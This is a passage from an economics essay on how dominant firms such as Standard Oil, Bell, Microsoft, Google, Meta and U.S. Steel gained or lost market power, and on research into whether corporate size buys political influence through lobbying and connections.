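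*Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* (Crane, 2012) describes the boldest version of this arrangement, the South Improvement scheme of 1871 and 1872. At a list price for shipping of $2.00 a barrel, a favored refiner would receive a 50-cent rebate on each barrel it shipped and a 50-cent "drawback" on each barrel an outside refiner shipped. If the two shipped equal amounts, the favored refiner would pay a net $1.00 a barrel and the outsider $2.00.

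Protests ended the scheme before it took effect. But in 1871 and 1872 Standard bought all except three or four of Cleveland's 35 to 40 refineries, and Rockefeller cited the planned rebates and drawbacks when he urged the owners to sell.

The threat also helps explain why the last few owners sold. When one company buys up most of an industry and raises the price, the remaining independents gain the most, because they can charge the higher price without having paid for the purchases. They would normally refuse to sell, but an owner who expected to pay twice as much as Standard for freight had much less reason to refuse.

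Standard's defenders say it simply shipped oil more cheaply. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* points out that railroads commonly gave rebates to large shippers of many goods. Standard also built its own tank cars when the railroads hesitated to invest in them. Crane reports a calculation for the Lake Shore railroad, which could run trains carrying only oil if it was sure of 60 carloads a day. A round trip between Cleveland and New York would then take 10 days instead of 30, so the railroad would need 600 cars instead of 1,800, and its investment would fall from $900,000 to $300,000.

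These savings were probably real, but they don't account for everything Standard received. Standard couldn't fill 60 cars a day by itself and had to pool its oil with that of other Cleveland refiners. Nobody has shown that the rebates were in proportion to the savings. Standard also stopped railroads from offering discounts to others, which it would not have needed to do if its low rate merely reflected low costs. Its agreement with the New York Central gave it a tenth of the freight on rivals' oil, calculated from Standard's own list rate, so the railroad owed Standard the same amount even if it secretly gave a rival a discount.

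Crane concludes that efficiency explains only part of the rebates and drawbacks. In *The "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, Klein (2012) reports that almost everyone agrees the special rates were crucial to Standard's rise. Priest (2012) calls Granitz and Klein's explanation the dominant one in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, though he thinks economists still don't understand Standard's success well. The evidence for freight advantages and buyouts is much stronger than for price wars.

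Standard's share then shrank for decades before the Supreme Court broke the company up in 1911. Williamson and colleagues give these figures for its share of the American market, in percent:

| | 1880 | 1899 | 1906–1911 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining capacity | 90–95 | 82 | 70, falling to 64 |
| Kerosene | 90–95 | 85 | 75 |
| Gasoline | – | 85 | 66 |
| Fuel oil | – | 85 | 31 |

Standard Oil held its original territory fairly well, and in 1899 it still controlled 88 percent of the crude oil from the Appalachian fields. But its control of eastern transport helped little when new fields opened in Texas, Oklahoma and California. In Texas, where the state had brought an antitrust case against Standard's affiliate, Standard bought only about a tenth of the Gulf Coast's oil. Gulf Oil and the Texas Company got their start with the rest. Refining still took little capital, so a newcomer with its own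 supply of crude could enter. Standard's control lasted about thirty years and had depended partly on where people happened to find oil.

### The Bell System and the independents

The Bell companies had a monopoly on the American telephone business until Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies then entered. Customers gained, according to *Historical Perspectives on Competition and Interconnection Between Local Exchange Companies* (Gabel and Weiman, 1998). The average price of Bell's local service fell from over $70 in 1894 to about $31 in 1910. The number of telephones per thousand people grew by 23.7 percent a year from 1894 to 1907, up from 9.7 percent a year under the monopoly. By 1907 the independents had almost half of all telephones.

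Bell refused to connect its lines to its competitors' lines, so a Bell customer could not call a neighbor who used an independent company. The network effect was too weak for this to ruin the smaller systems, because most people only wanted to call a few others. Bell engineers who studied calls in Buffalo in 1891 found that the median customer called fewer than 30 different telephones in a month, or 1.6 percent of those in the exchange. A family could do without the larger network if its doctor, grocer and relatives were all on the smaller one.

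Businesses needed more connections than households did. In Buffalo, over half of business customers made at least one long-distance call in one month, compared with 17 percent of households. A refusal to connect therefore hurt an independent telephone company most when it wanted to serve large firms with customers in other cities.

The independents often didn't want to connect either. *Universal Service* (Mueller 1997) argues that this separation helps explain why the telephone spread so fast. When two companies' subscribers couldn't call each other, each company had to extend its lines into new towns and neighborhoods to give its subscribers more people to call.

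Bell changed course after 1907, when Theodore Vail returned to run its parent company, AT&T. It bought some competitors and let others connect if they accepted its technical standards. By 1914 the Bell companies owned 55 percent of American telephones. Including the independents connected to them, the share was 85 percent, up from 63 percent in 1907. Prices leveled off during this period, and growth in telephones per person slowed to 5.1 percent a year.

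In December 1913, to avoid a federal lawsuit, AT&T promised to sell its shares in the telegraph company Western Union, stop acquiring independent telephone companies, and connect its long-distance lines to theirs. The independents called the letter containing these promises, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, a gift from "Santa Claus Bell". A century later, a document from the FCC, the American telecommunications regulator, described it as a milestone in AT&T's strategy to dominate the market.

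AT&T's promise to stop buying still left room for purchases. From 1914 to 1917, it bought about 221,000 telephone stations and sold about 43,000, according to the website History of Computer Communications. In 1921 the Willis-Graham Act let telephone companies merge with official approval, and over the next 13 years the federal regulator approved 271 of 274 acquisitions. By 1939 Bell had 83 percent of the country's telephones and 98 percent of its long-distance wire, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*.

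Bell's defenders could say that a telephone system works best as a single network. Many customers agreed, especially businesses that had to pay for two telephones to reach everyone in town. But lower running costs at larger exchanges don't explain why Bell won. With manual switchboards, the cost per subscriber rose as an exchange grew, because operators had more possible connections to handle. Customers wanted to be able to call everyone, and separate companies can provide that by joining their lines.

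Gabel and Weiman argue, however, that once Bell and the independents joined their lines, the companies divided up territory and had less reason to compete for new subscribers. They also think the telephone market was maturing by 1907, so growth would probably have slowed anyway.

Bell lost nearly half the market while it refused to connect with competitors, so the refusal did not preserve its monopoly. It recovered by buying some competitors and connecting others on its own terms, and later by getting official approval to buy more. Demand for a single network made all of this easier, but that demand could have been met without a single owner.

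### Microsoft and the browser

In the late 1990s, Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 95 percent of personal computers with Intel-compatible processors. Rivals faced what Thomas Penfield Jackson, the judge in Microsoft's antitrust trial, called the applications barrier to entry. Most people want an operating system that runs many programs, and most programmers write for the system that most people have, so even a better operating system would have had trouble attracting users and programs. IBM's OS/2 had about 2,500 programs at its peak, when Windows had some 70,000.

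Web browsers, by contrast, were new and contested. Netscape's Navigator had around 80 percent of browser use in early 1996, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer had about 5 percent. Navigator worried Microsoft because it ran on several operating systems. If programmers could write software for Navigator instead of Windows, the same program would work on any computer with the browser. The number of Windows programs would then matter much less, and a rival could compete on the quality of its operating system.

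Microsoft made it hard for Netscape to distribute its browser, Navigator, through the two cheapest channels, new computers and the software that internet providers gave their customers. Microsoft's Windows licenses forbade computer makers from removing Internet Explorer's icon or changing the startup sequence to promote another browser. AOL, then the largest internet provider, agreed to favor Internet Explorer in exchange for a place on the Windows desktop. Microsoft also threatened to stop making Office for Apple's computers unless Apple made Internet Explorer its default browser. People could still download Navigator, but this was slow over a telephone line.

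By 1998 Navigator's share had fallen to about half, and within a few years Internet Explorer had more than 90 percent. Microsoft replied that it had made a better browser and given it away. This was partly true. Internet Explorer improved quickly, and reviewers came to rate it about as highly as Navigator. A free browser was also a good deal for customers, whatever Microsoft's motives.

In June 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld the main finding, that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly in operating systems. It condemned most of the license restrictions on computer makers, the exclusive deals with internet providers, and the threat to Apple, among other conduct. But it did not condemn Microsoft for improving its browser or giving it away. It rejected the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolize browsers, and told the lower court to reconsider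 whether tying the browser to Windows was illegal. It threw out Jackson's order to split the company in two. Microsoft and the Justice Department settled later that year.

The ruling doesn't establish that Windows would have lost its lead if Microsoft had behaved differently. Jackson found too little evidence that Navigator would by then have brought real competition to operating systems. The appeals court required only that the conduct be reasonably capable of helping Microsoft keep its monopoly, since otherwise a company could escape blame by crushing rivals before anyone could tell how dangerous they were. This is a sensible rule for a court, but it doesn't settle how much effect the conduct had. The contracts very likely sped up Navigator's decline, but it is harder to say how much they helped Windows.

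### Google's payments for default placement

Google was one of many search engines in the late 1990s, and few people dispute that it overtook the others by giving better results. It handled about 80 percent of American searches by 2009 and nearly 90 percent by 2020, when its share on phones was about 95 percent. Google pays Apple, the browser maker Mozilla, phone makers and mobile carriers a share of its advertising revenue to make it the default search engine. In 2021 these payments came to more than $26 billion, and about half of all American searches went through the defaults they covered.

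In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used these contracts to maintain its monopoly illegally. Search engines improve with data on what people search for and which results they click. In Mehta's view, the contracts kept rivals from getting enough searches to improve, and from earning enough to bid for better placement.

An auction for the default tends to favor the leader even if the rival is just as good. Suppose the leader earns 100 with the default and the rival earns nothing. If the rival wins the default, the leader earns 40 and the rival 30. Their combined profit is lower because they now compete for users and advertisers. The leader will therefore pay up to 60 to keep the default, while the rival will pay no more than 30 to get it. The leader can outbid the rival and keep its position, and the company selling the default profits from the bidding.

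In its appeal, Google says it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square". It argues that rivals were free to make better offers, and that there is no evidence Apple or Mozilla would have chosen a rival without the agreements, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). Mehta had agreed that Google had the best search engine.

The evidence from browsers with other defaults is mixed. In Microsoft's Edge, where Bing is the default, about 80 percent of searches go to Bing, far more than its share elsewhere. But people who dislike Bing may also avoid Edge, so this probably overstates the effect of the default. When Mozilla made Yahoo the default in Firefox in 2014, many users switched back to Google. Defaults seem to keep many people who have no strong preference, while others will change the setting to get Google. Google would probably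 have led the market without the contracts, but with a smaller share and a stronger competitor.

In September 2025, Mehta imposed milder remedies than the government had wanted. Google may not make exclusive contracts and must share some search data and results with competitors, but it can keep paying to be the default search engine and does not have to sell Chrome. Mehta gave weight to new competition from AI chatbots and to the harm a payment ban might do to companies such as Mozilla.

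The remedies took effect in February 2026, but by late May Google had not yet had to hand over any data. A technical committee still had to settle the license terms, the privacy safeguards, and which companies would qualify as competitors. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling, or at least to keep AI companies such as OpenAI from getting the data.

The Justice Department and the states want more than they won, and in July 2026 they asked the court to consider a ban on default payments (Perlman, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). In October the states argued that without a ban, Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). This is a fair objection if the contracts made Google richer and its rivals weaker. In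 an ordinary auction with no exclusivity clause, the leader in the example above would still outbid the other company. The court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

### Meta and the purchase of young rivals

The same court will hear the government's case against Meta that month. Meta, then called Facebook, bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 for about $1 billion, when Instagram had 13 employees. Two years later it agreed to pay about $19 billion for the messaging service WhatsApp. Social networking had been competitive, and Facebook had overtaken Myspace. Instagram and WhatsApp were both growing fast on phones, where Facebook was weak. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written in a 2008 email that it was better to buy than to compete.

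Regulators did not oppose either purchase at the time. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in 2020 to make Meta sell both companies. It lost in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta had no monopoly in social media. The FTC has appealed, as Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions* reports.

The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, in which Meta was dominant and Snapchat was its main rival. But people now use Facebook and Instagram largely to watch videos by strangers, which they can also do on TikTok and YouTube. Meta told the appeals court in its brief that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Boasberg included TikTok and YouTube in the market, which made Meta's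 share too small for a monopoly.

The FTC's appeal argues in part that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case came to trial (Koenig 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). Meta replies that competition from TikTok and YouTube today settles the question (Koenig 2026, *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*).

A company's present position matters a great deal to a court deciding whether to break it up, but judging whether buying rivals works also requires looking at the years since the purchase. TikTok only became a major competitor in the United States after 2018. If an independent Instagram would have challenged Facebook before then, the purchase protected Facebook for several years, even if Facebook has no monopoly now. But Instagram might have grown more slowly without Facebook's money and engineers.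 Boasberg's ruling leaves open what would have happened, and there is no way to test it.

Drug companies provide a better test, because researchers can follow a drug project after a sale and compare it with others. *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, examined more than 16,000 drug projects to see how often buyers shut projects down to protect their own products. Some acquired projects overlapped with something the buyer already had, meaning that both treated the same disease in the same way. The paper compared these with acquired projects that did not overlap.

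Most drug projects fail whoever owns them, so we can't tell from one abandoned project whether the buyer killed it. But acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's products were about 23 percent less likely to continue than those that didn't. If overlapping projects would otherwise have continued at the same rate as the others, the buyers killed about 23 percent of them. Somewhat under a quarter of all acquisitions involved an overlap, so buyers killed the project in a little over 5 percent of all acquisitions. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the share at between 5.3 and 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their data.

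The effect was strongest where the buyer had few competitors and its own patent still had years to run. This pattern fits buyers protecting their profits, and it is hard to explain if they were just bad at running acquired projects. Still, more than nine in ten acquisitions were not made to shut down a competing project. But the estimate leaves out purchases like Instagram, where the buyer develops the acquired product but removes an independent competitor.

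### Which tactics need a dominant position

Any company with enough money, or shares that others will accept, can buy its rivals. McGee made this point about Standard Oil, which had only about a tenth of the refining business when it started buying. He thought predatory pricing could not explain how a firm becomes dominant, because the firm would already need monopoly profits from elsewhere to pay for the price war. A small company can also sell below cost to attract customers, but it is less able to recover the money by raising prices later, since its competitors will remain.

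A dominant company can afford to outbid others for a young rival because, as when it bids to be the default, it is paying to protect the profits it already earns. A startup's owners may therefore do best by selling to the company they were about to challenge.

Small companies can use exclusive contracts too, but they do much less harm with them. If a small brewer pays one pub to sell only its beer, other brewers can sell to the pub next door. If a large brewer has the same contract with half the pubs in the country, a new brewer may not find enough customers to cover its costs.

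Refusing to connect with a rival helps a leading company only if its network is much larger. Suppose one telephone company has 900 subscribers, another has 100, and they cut the line between them. The large company's customers can no longer reach 10 percent of the town's subscribers, while the small company's customers can no longer reach 90 percent. If each company had 500 subscribers, both would lose equally, and Bell and the independents were roughly that evenly matched nationally by 1907. Even a 900-to-100 split matters less if people call only a few friends, as most did in Buffalo.

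Some tactics are available only to dominant companies. Computer makers accepted Microsoft's restrictions because they couldn't sell many computers without Windows, and they would have refused similar demands from a small software company. Standard Oil could get a railroad to offer it 50 cents for each barrel its competitors shipped because it was already a large shipper and could become larger by buying out neighboring refiners. A railroad would not have made that offer to a minor refiner.

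American law against monopolization applies mainly to companies that are already dominant or close to it. Before a company reaches that point, the main legal obstacle is merger control, which in several of these cases either did not exist or did not stop the purchase. Standard bought most of Cleveland's refineries 18 years before Congress passed the Sherman Act, the first federal antitrust law. Regulators allowed Facebook to buy Instagram after only a few months.

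## Political power: does size buy influence, and does influence keep firms large?

In 1921, Congress made it easier for AT&T to buy its competitors. If large companies can often get favorable laws and official decisions, competition may not limit them even where customers are free to leave. This argument combines two claims: that large companies have more political influence than small ones, and that this influence helps them stay large.

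### A loop between money and power

The economist Luigi Zingales argues that a company can use money to gain political power and then use that power to make more money. He calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. According to CFA Institute's *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm (Digest Summary)* (2018), how far this circle goes depends on six conditions outside the market, including the state of the media, the independence of prosecutors and courts, and campaign finance laws. The same company could therefore have great influence in one country and little in another.

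As ProMarket explains, Zingales argues against a common view in economics that a company is only a bundle of contracts, with no more authority than either party to an ordinary bargain. Such a company would have no power to change the law. Zingales points out that ten of the world's thirty largest companies and governments by revenue in 2015 were companies, each taking in more than the government of Switzerland, Norway or Russia. Revenue overstates a company's power, though, because most of it goes to suppliers and staff, and a company can't pass laws or collect taxes.

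### From size to influence

Most listed American companies don't lobby the federal government. *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation* (Huneeus and Kim, 2018) matched more than a million lobbying reports to public companies and found that only 766 of 7,646 companies lobbied in 2017. Companies that lobby are much larger than the rest, and among them the larger ones spend more.

The largest Italian companies were already more likely to have political connections in 1911. Faccio and McConnell, in *Impediments to the Schumpeterian Process in the Replacement of Large Firms*, used a business directory to study 793 companies from that year. About 26 percent of them had a politician among their directors or officers, compared with 60 percent of the twenty largest.

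These figures don't show that growing larger makes a company more political. A heavily regulated industry might produce large companies and also give them many reasons to lobby. Mergers provide a better test, because they suddenly reduce the number of competitors while the companies' combined size stays much the same.

Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, studied mergers among American companies from 1999 to 2017. They treated companies that would later merge as one unit from the start. If one company spends $200,000 on lobbying and the other spends $100,000 before they merge, only spending above $300,000 after the merger can count as an effect of merging. They also controlled for the unit's total revenue.

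Companies choose when to merge, and they might merge just when they have other reasons to lobby. Cowgill and colleagues therefore used two methods. First, they compared each unit's spending before and after its mergers. Second, because mergers come in waves, they predicted each unit's mergers from the number taking place in the industries where it had originally earned its revenue, and tested whether these predicted mergers led to more lobbying.

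| Average effect of one merger | Before and after | Merger waves |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying per half-year | +$69,000 to $74,000 | +$142,000 to $179,000 |
| Campaign contributions per half-year | +$3,900 to $4,500 | +$9,400 to $11,100 |
| Chance of having started an in-house lobbying team | +1.5 points | +6.7 to 7.3 points |

Lobbying rose after mergers by an estimated 15 to 35 percent of what the merging companies usually spend. The results for campaign contributions are less certain. Lobbying rose most when the companies were large or belonged to the same industry, and trade associations also spent more after mergers in their industry. Companies that set up their own lobbying team lobbied in 87 percent of the remaining half-years, which suggests that the increase tends to last.

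The second method doesn't fully solve the problem of timing, because whatever sets off a merger wave, such as new foreign competition, may also give companies a reason to lobby. But the first method gave similar results when the researchers allowed for anything that affected a whole industry in a given half-year. They also found little sign of extra lobbying in the six months before a merger. Extra lobbying in that period would have suggested that companies mainly wanted regulators to approve the deal.

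Cowgill and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani that found no strong relationship between the concentration of an industry and the concentration of its lobbying. Both findings can be true, because if every company in an industry doubles its lobbying, total spending doubles but each company's share stays the same. A more serious limitation is that lobbying budgets don't measure whether the lobbying succeeds in influencing policy.

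### From influence to lasting size

Faccio and McConnell looked for the effects of political influence over a century. They used old business directories to list the twenty largest companies in each of 60 present-day countries around 1910, ranked by book equity (the shareholders' stake in the company's accounts). Of these 1,115 companies, 152, or 13.6 percent, were still among their country's twenty largest in 2018. The share is 16.2 percent if we exclude the 11 countries that became communist and abolished private business. AT&T was the only company from the United States, Japan or Venezuela that was still in its country's top twenty.

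Even among these giants, larger companies were more likely to stay in the top twenty. According to the paper's introduction, a company one standard deviation larger than its country's average had a 20.5 percent chance of staying there, compared with 13.6 percent overall. The regression table gives a slightly smaller increase, of 6.5 percentage points.

For 19 countries, Faccio and McConnell could also identify companies with a director or officer in parliament or the central government. About 30 percent of the giants had such a connection, and it raised their chance of staying in the top twenty by 11.5 percentage points. Only 10 percent of all the giants in these countries stayed, which implies rates of roughly 18 percent for connected companies and 6.5 percent for the others. These rates correspond to half-lives in the top twenty of about 44 years and 27 years.

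The sample had only 331 companies, about 33 of which stayed in the top twenty, so the estimate could change considerably if a few companies had fared differently. The effect also falls to 7.5 points when the analysis compares companies in the same industry, excludes communist countries and accounts for state ownership. Comparing within industries matters because banks, for example, might attract politicians and also outlast other businesses. In this stricter comparison, the effect of size also shrinks and could be due to chance.

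Size seems to help companies more when they have political connections. Among companies without them, one standard deviation of size added only about 3 percentage points to the probability of staying on top, which could again be due to chance. Among connected companies, it added about 7. Companies that shared directors with other large firms or banks did no better over the century, and neither did those in the new industries of the time, such as electricity and cars.

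Faccio and McConnell repeated the exercise for 2000 to 2018 with listed companies of all sizes, using data on political connections in 47 countries. A connection raised a company's chance of being in the top twenty in 2018 by 2.5 to 3 percentage points, which is large compared with the average chance of 2.2 percent. But the statistical evidence is weak, because luck would produce a result this strong 6 to 10 percent of the time even if connections had no effect.

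### Are connected companies simply better?

In the data from 2000, the estimated effect of political connections did not shrink when Faccio and McConnell controlled for each company's profitability, research spending and stock market value relative to book equity. They controlled for these because well-run companies might both attract politicians and last longer, even if the connections themselves had no effect.

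The study had no profit figures for most companies in 1910, so it used the Italian directory instead. Politically connected companies in Italy were slightly less profitable than the others, and investors valued them slightly less, though both differences could be due to chance. This is some evidence that Italian politicians had not simply joined the best companies, but it covers only one country and one year.

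Another test is whether political connections help companies less in countries open to foreign trade and capital. Connections should help less there if connected companies last because governments protect them, rather than because they are good companies. In this theory, cheap imports can undercut a protected company, and foreign money can finance its domestic challengers.

Three of four tests supported this prediction. In one, a standard deviation more openness reduced a connected company's chance of staying on top by more than 8 percentage points. Openness to trade alone, or to capital alone, had no clear effect. The measures are crude. The trade figures used for the companies of 1910 begin in 1960, and one test uses telephones per person in 1914 to represent openness to capital. That test did not support the prediction, though a test of the later companies using the same telephone measure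 did. These results are too weak to establish Faccio and McConnell's conclusion that connections help only in closed economies, but they make it harder to believe that connected companies last just because they are better.

Fiat is the researchers' main example. It was only the 48th largest company in Italy in 1911. One of its directors, Count Eugenio Rebaudengo, served in parliament, and a founder, Giovanni Agnelli, became a senator in 1923. In 1930 Italy raised its tariff on imported cars from 60 percent to over 100 percent and added quotas, and it continued to protect its car industry after the Second World War. Fiat was among the country's twenty largest companies in 1980, 2000 and 2018. But the government may have wanted a domestic car industry for its own reasons, in which case Fiat would have benefited even without political connections.

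Researchers have much better data on modern Italy. In *Connecting to Power*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023) combined records of all Italian companies, workers and politicians from 1993 to 2014 to identify companies that employed a politician. They found that market leaders were much more likely than their competitors to employ a politician, but much less likely to innovate. Companies that employed a politician survived longer and grew faster in sales and employment, but not in productivity.

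They confirmed this last result by studying close elections. Chance largely decides a very close vote, so companies connected to the winners should otherwise resemble those connected to the losers. If the connected companies had just been better run, their productivity should have grown faster too. In the researchers' model, connections relieve a company of bureaucratic burdens that its rivals still bear. This may also discourage new rivals, and Faccio and McConnell note that fewer companies entered the Italian industries where connections were most common.

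Huneeus and Kim found a similar effect on sales in the United States, using changes in the membership of congressional committees. A company's lobbying should become more valuable when a member of Congress from a nearby district joins a committee that handles bills the company cares about. They estimated that 10 percent more lobbying raises a company's revenue by 3 percent. The estimate is too high if the new committee member also helps local companies that haven't lobbied more, for instance by steering government contracts to them.

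With this estimate we can roughly calculate the strength of Zingales's loop. Suppose that a company's lobbying grows in proportion to its revenue. If revenue rises by 10 percent, the company lobbies 10 percent more, which raises revenue by another 3 percent. That leads to 3 percent more lobbying and another 0.9 percent of revenue, and so on:

10 + 3 + 0.9 + 0.27 + … ≈ 14.3 percent

The feedback loop between lobbying and revenue makes the company larger, but the growth soon fades. It would continue without limit only if 10 percent more lobbying brought in at least 10 percent more revenue.

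### Why is there so little money in politics?

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why Americans spent so little on politics. Campaign contributions came to about $200 million, while the government spent hundreds of billions. If influence is valuable, companies should be willing to pay much more for it. Huneeus and Kim found that spending on lobbying is more than six times as large as campaign contributions from political committees, but still tiny compared with a federal budget of about $4 trillion.

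Tullock's puzzle also casts doubt on Huneeus and Kim's estimate of how much lobbying increases a company's sales. Take a company with sales of $1 billion that spends $500,000 a year on lobbying. By their figures, another $50,000 would bring in $30 million of sales, or $3 million of profit at a 10 percent margin. It's hard to see why a company would pass up a return of sixty to one. Their estimate of the damage to the whole economy has also changed. In 2018 they calculated that lobbying lowered American productivity by 22 percent, but a later version, Huneeus and Kim (2021), *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, found that ending it would raise productivity by 6 percent. Choi (2021), in *Lobbying, Trade, and Misallocation*, shows that lobbying can even raise productivity if the most productive companies face the heaviest burdens and lobby to reduce them.

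One answer to Tullock is that money may not be what limits influence. A legislator has little time and a reputation to protect, so a company that doubles its budget won't necessarily get twice as much help. Companies can also gain influence in ways that lobbying reports don't show, such as appointing a politician to the board or opening a plant in a legislator's district. Low spending is therefore consistent with companies having either a lot of influence or very little.

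Studies disagree about what companies gain from lobbying. *Capital-Based Corporate Tax Benefits* (Arayavechkit, Saffie and Shin) found that companies that lobby pay lower effective tax rates than similar companies that don't. But *Is Lobbying Valuable?* (Lee and Lincoln, 2020) found that lobbying is associated with lower market value. It used several methods, including one meant to separate the effect of lobbying from existing differences between companies.

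### When governments and small firms push back

Size can make a company a target for governments, as it did for Standard Oil before its breakup in 1911. AIER, a free-market research institute, objects that Zingales overlooks the possibility of governments taking control of large companies. Governments have often done this. In the 17 non-communist countries where Faccio and McConnell had data on both ownership and connections, the state owned at least 42 percent of the largest companies of 1910 at some point in the following century. Those companies were about 15 percentage points less likely to stay in the top twenty. Governments may have taken over companies that were already failing, but being large clearly did not prevent a takeover.

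American companies don't seem to face more political trouble after a typical merger. Cowgill and colleagues used a measure of how much time companies spend discussing political risk on investor calls, and found no increase. But only about a third of the companies in their sample hold such calls, and an average can easily miss the rare case in which a government breaks up a very large company.

Many small companies can also defeat a few large ones, as American grocers did against A&P in 1936. Small businesses have owners and employees in almost every electoral district, which gives legislators a reason to listen to them. But they find it hard to share the cost of lobbying. If a law is worth $1,000 to each of 50,000 grocers, it is worth $50 million to them together, but no single grocer will pay $100,000 for a lobbyist, while a chain that stands to lose $20 million will.

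Trade associations can solve this problem by collecting fees from their members. Cowgill and colleagues cite research by Bombardini and Trebbi showing that companies in competitive industries are more likely to lobby through associations, while those in concentrated industries more often lobby alone. In Huneeus and Kim's data, business associations account for a small fraction of lobbying spending. The grocers' success may therefore be unusual, though lobbying budgets don't measure how many votes a group can deliver.

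### Rivals as allies and opponents

Competition affects lobbying partly by changing what a favorable policy is worth. In Cowgill and colleagues' model, a government can do an industry a favor, such as taxing a foreign substitute, which raises the price buyers will pay for any given quantity by R. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the companies compete on quantity:

price = A + R − total quantity

combined profit of N companies = N × (A + R − 1)² / (N + 1)²

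Here A measures how much buyers want the product. When there are many sellers, they compete away most of the gain by producing more until the price is again close to cost. The government would rather not grant the favor, and the industry has to make up for this with lobbying worth w × R² / 2, where w measures the government's reluctance. The two sides settle on the R that makes combined profit minus this cost as large as possible. Cowgill and colleagues compare two companies with the monopoly they form by merging. With A at 11 and w at 2, the same calculation for different numbers of sellers gives:

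| Sellers | Combined profit without the favor | Size of the favor (R) | Total lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 3.3 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The monopolist earns three times the combined profit of the ten competitors but lobbies about fourteen times as much. Market competition therefore reduces both the money available for lobbying and the incentive to spend it.

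The model assumes that companies with a common interest share the cost of lobbying without difficulty. In practice, each may wait for the others to pay, as with the grocers. Cowgill and colleagues emphasized this problem in a 2021 version of their paper. A merger then increases lobbying for another reason, because the combined company receives more of the benefit and has fewer others to wait for.

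But rivals don't always want the same policy. A market leader may lobby for a licensing rule while a challenger lobbies against it. Much of their spending then cancels out, and a merger between them would end the conflict and reduce lobbying. A 2022 version by Cowgill and colleagues allows for this, so in theory a merger can raise or lower lobbying. In their data, lobbying rose on average after mergers, which suggests that shared interests usually matter more than conflicts, at least among companies that merge.

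Rivals may be more likely to agree when they are similar in size. In the model in *The Distributional Effects of Lobbying* (Valdez, 2022), companies of different sizes want different entry fees and fixed operating costs. A safety rule that costs every company $1 million a year would ruin one with $2 million in sales but hardly affect one with $1 billion. Two large companies that compete for the same customers can both support the rule because it removes smaller competitors.

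Those smaller competitors may not be lobbying to object. Huneeus and Kim found that the median lobbied bill attracted just two interest groups, and that companies often lobby on very narrow matters, such as the treatment of a single product. The two groups may be opponents, or they may be allies with nobody lobbying against them. Foreign companies are harder to include in such an alliance, which may be why political connections seem to help less in open economies. But a government can shut foreign competitors out, as Italy did with its car tariffs in 1930.

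## When dominant firms lost their position

Size, money and political connections have often failed to keep a company dominant. U.S. Steel, the grocery chain A&P, Kodak, Nokia, IBM and Intel all led their industries and later lost much of their position. Some of these declines took decades, and others only a few years.

### U.S. Steel

The banker J. P. Morgan formed U.S. Steel in 1901 by combining companies that had already absorbed about 180 iron and steel firms. According to Warren's *Big Steel*, it immediately made two thirds of America's raw steel and 30 percent of the world's. By the 1930s its share of the American market had fallen to one third. *Losing to Win* (McCraw and Reinhardt, 1989) attributes the decline to weaknesses in the company's organization and to its chairman, Elbert Gary, who wanted stable prices and feared an antitrust case.

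Gary held prices steady while smaller steelmakers charged less and took orders. In 1911 he told government investigators that the heads of his subsidiaries had complained that this was building up their competitors. He added that U.S. Steel had started with too much of the business in tubes, wire and tinplate, and that he meant to let its share fall. The government sued soon afterwards, but the Supreme Court ruled for the company in 1920, and its opinion emphasized the rivals' growth.

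A falling market share doesn't prove that a company lacks market power. Suppose a company sells 67 units a year at a profit of $10 each, and loses 2 percent of its sales every year because its price is high. After thirty years it sells about 36.5 units and earns $365 a year. If it had cut its profit to $4 a unit and kept every customer, it would earn $268 a year. The high price earns it more in each of the thirty years, even though it loses almost half its sales. Stigler thought U.S. Steel shrank on purpose in this way. Reback, who studied how share prices reacted to the merger, concluded that investors expected it to bring power over prices. McCraw and Reinhardt doubt that Gary was making such a calculation, and too little data survives to settle the question.

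U.S. Steel's decline was fairly ordinary. *The Decline of Dominant Firms, 1905–1929* (Caves, Fortunato and Ghemawat, 1984) studied 42 American manufacturers that had once dominated their industries. McCraw and Reinhardt report, from the same research, that the average market share of 34 such companies fell from 69 percent in 1905 to 45 percent in 1929. At that rate, a share halves in about 39 years. Companies in industries that were harder to enter lost share more slowly or earned higher profits.

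Imported steel can't explain U.S. Steel's early loss of market share. The United States became a net importer of steel only in the late 1950s, according to *Steel Industry*, long after the company's share had halved.

### A&P

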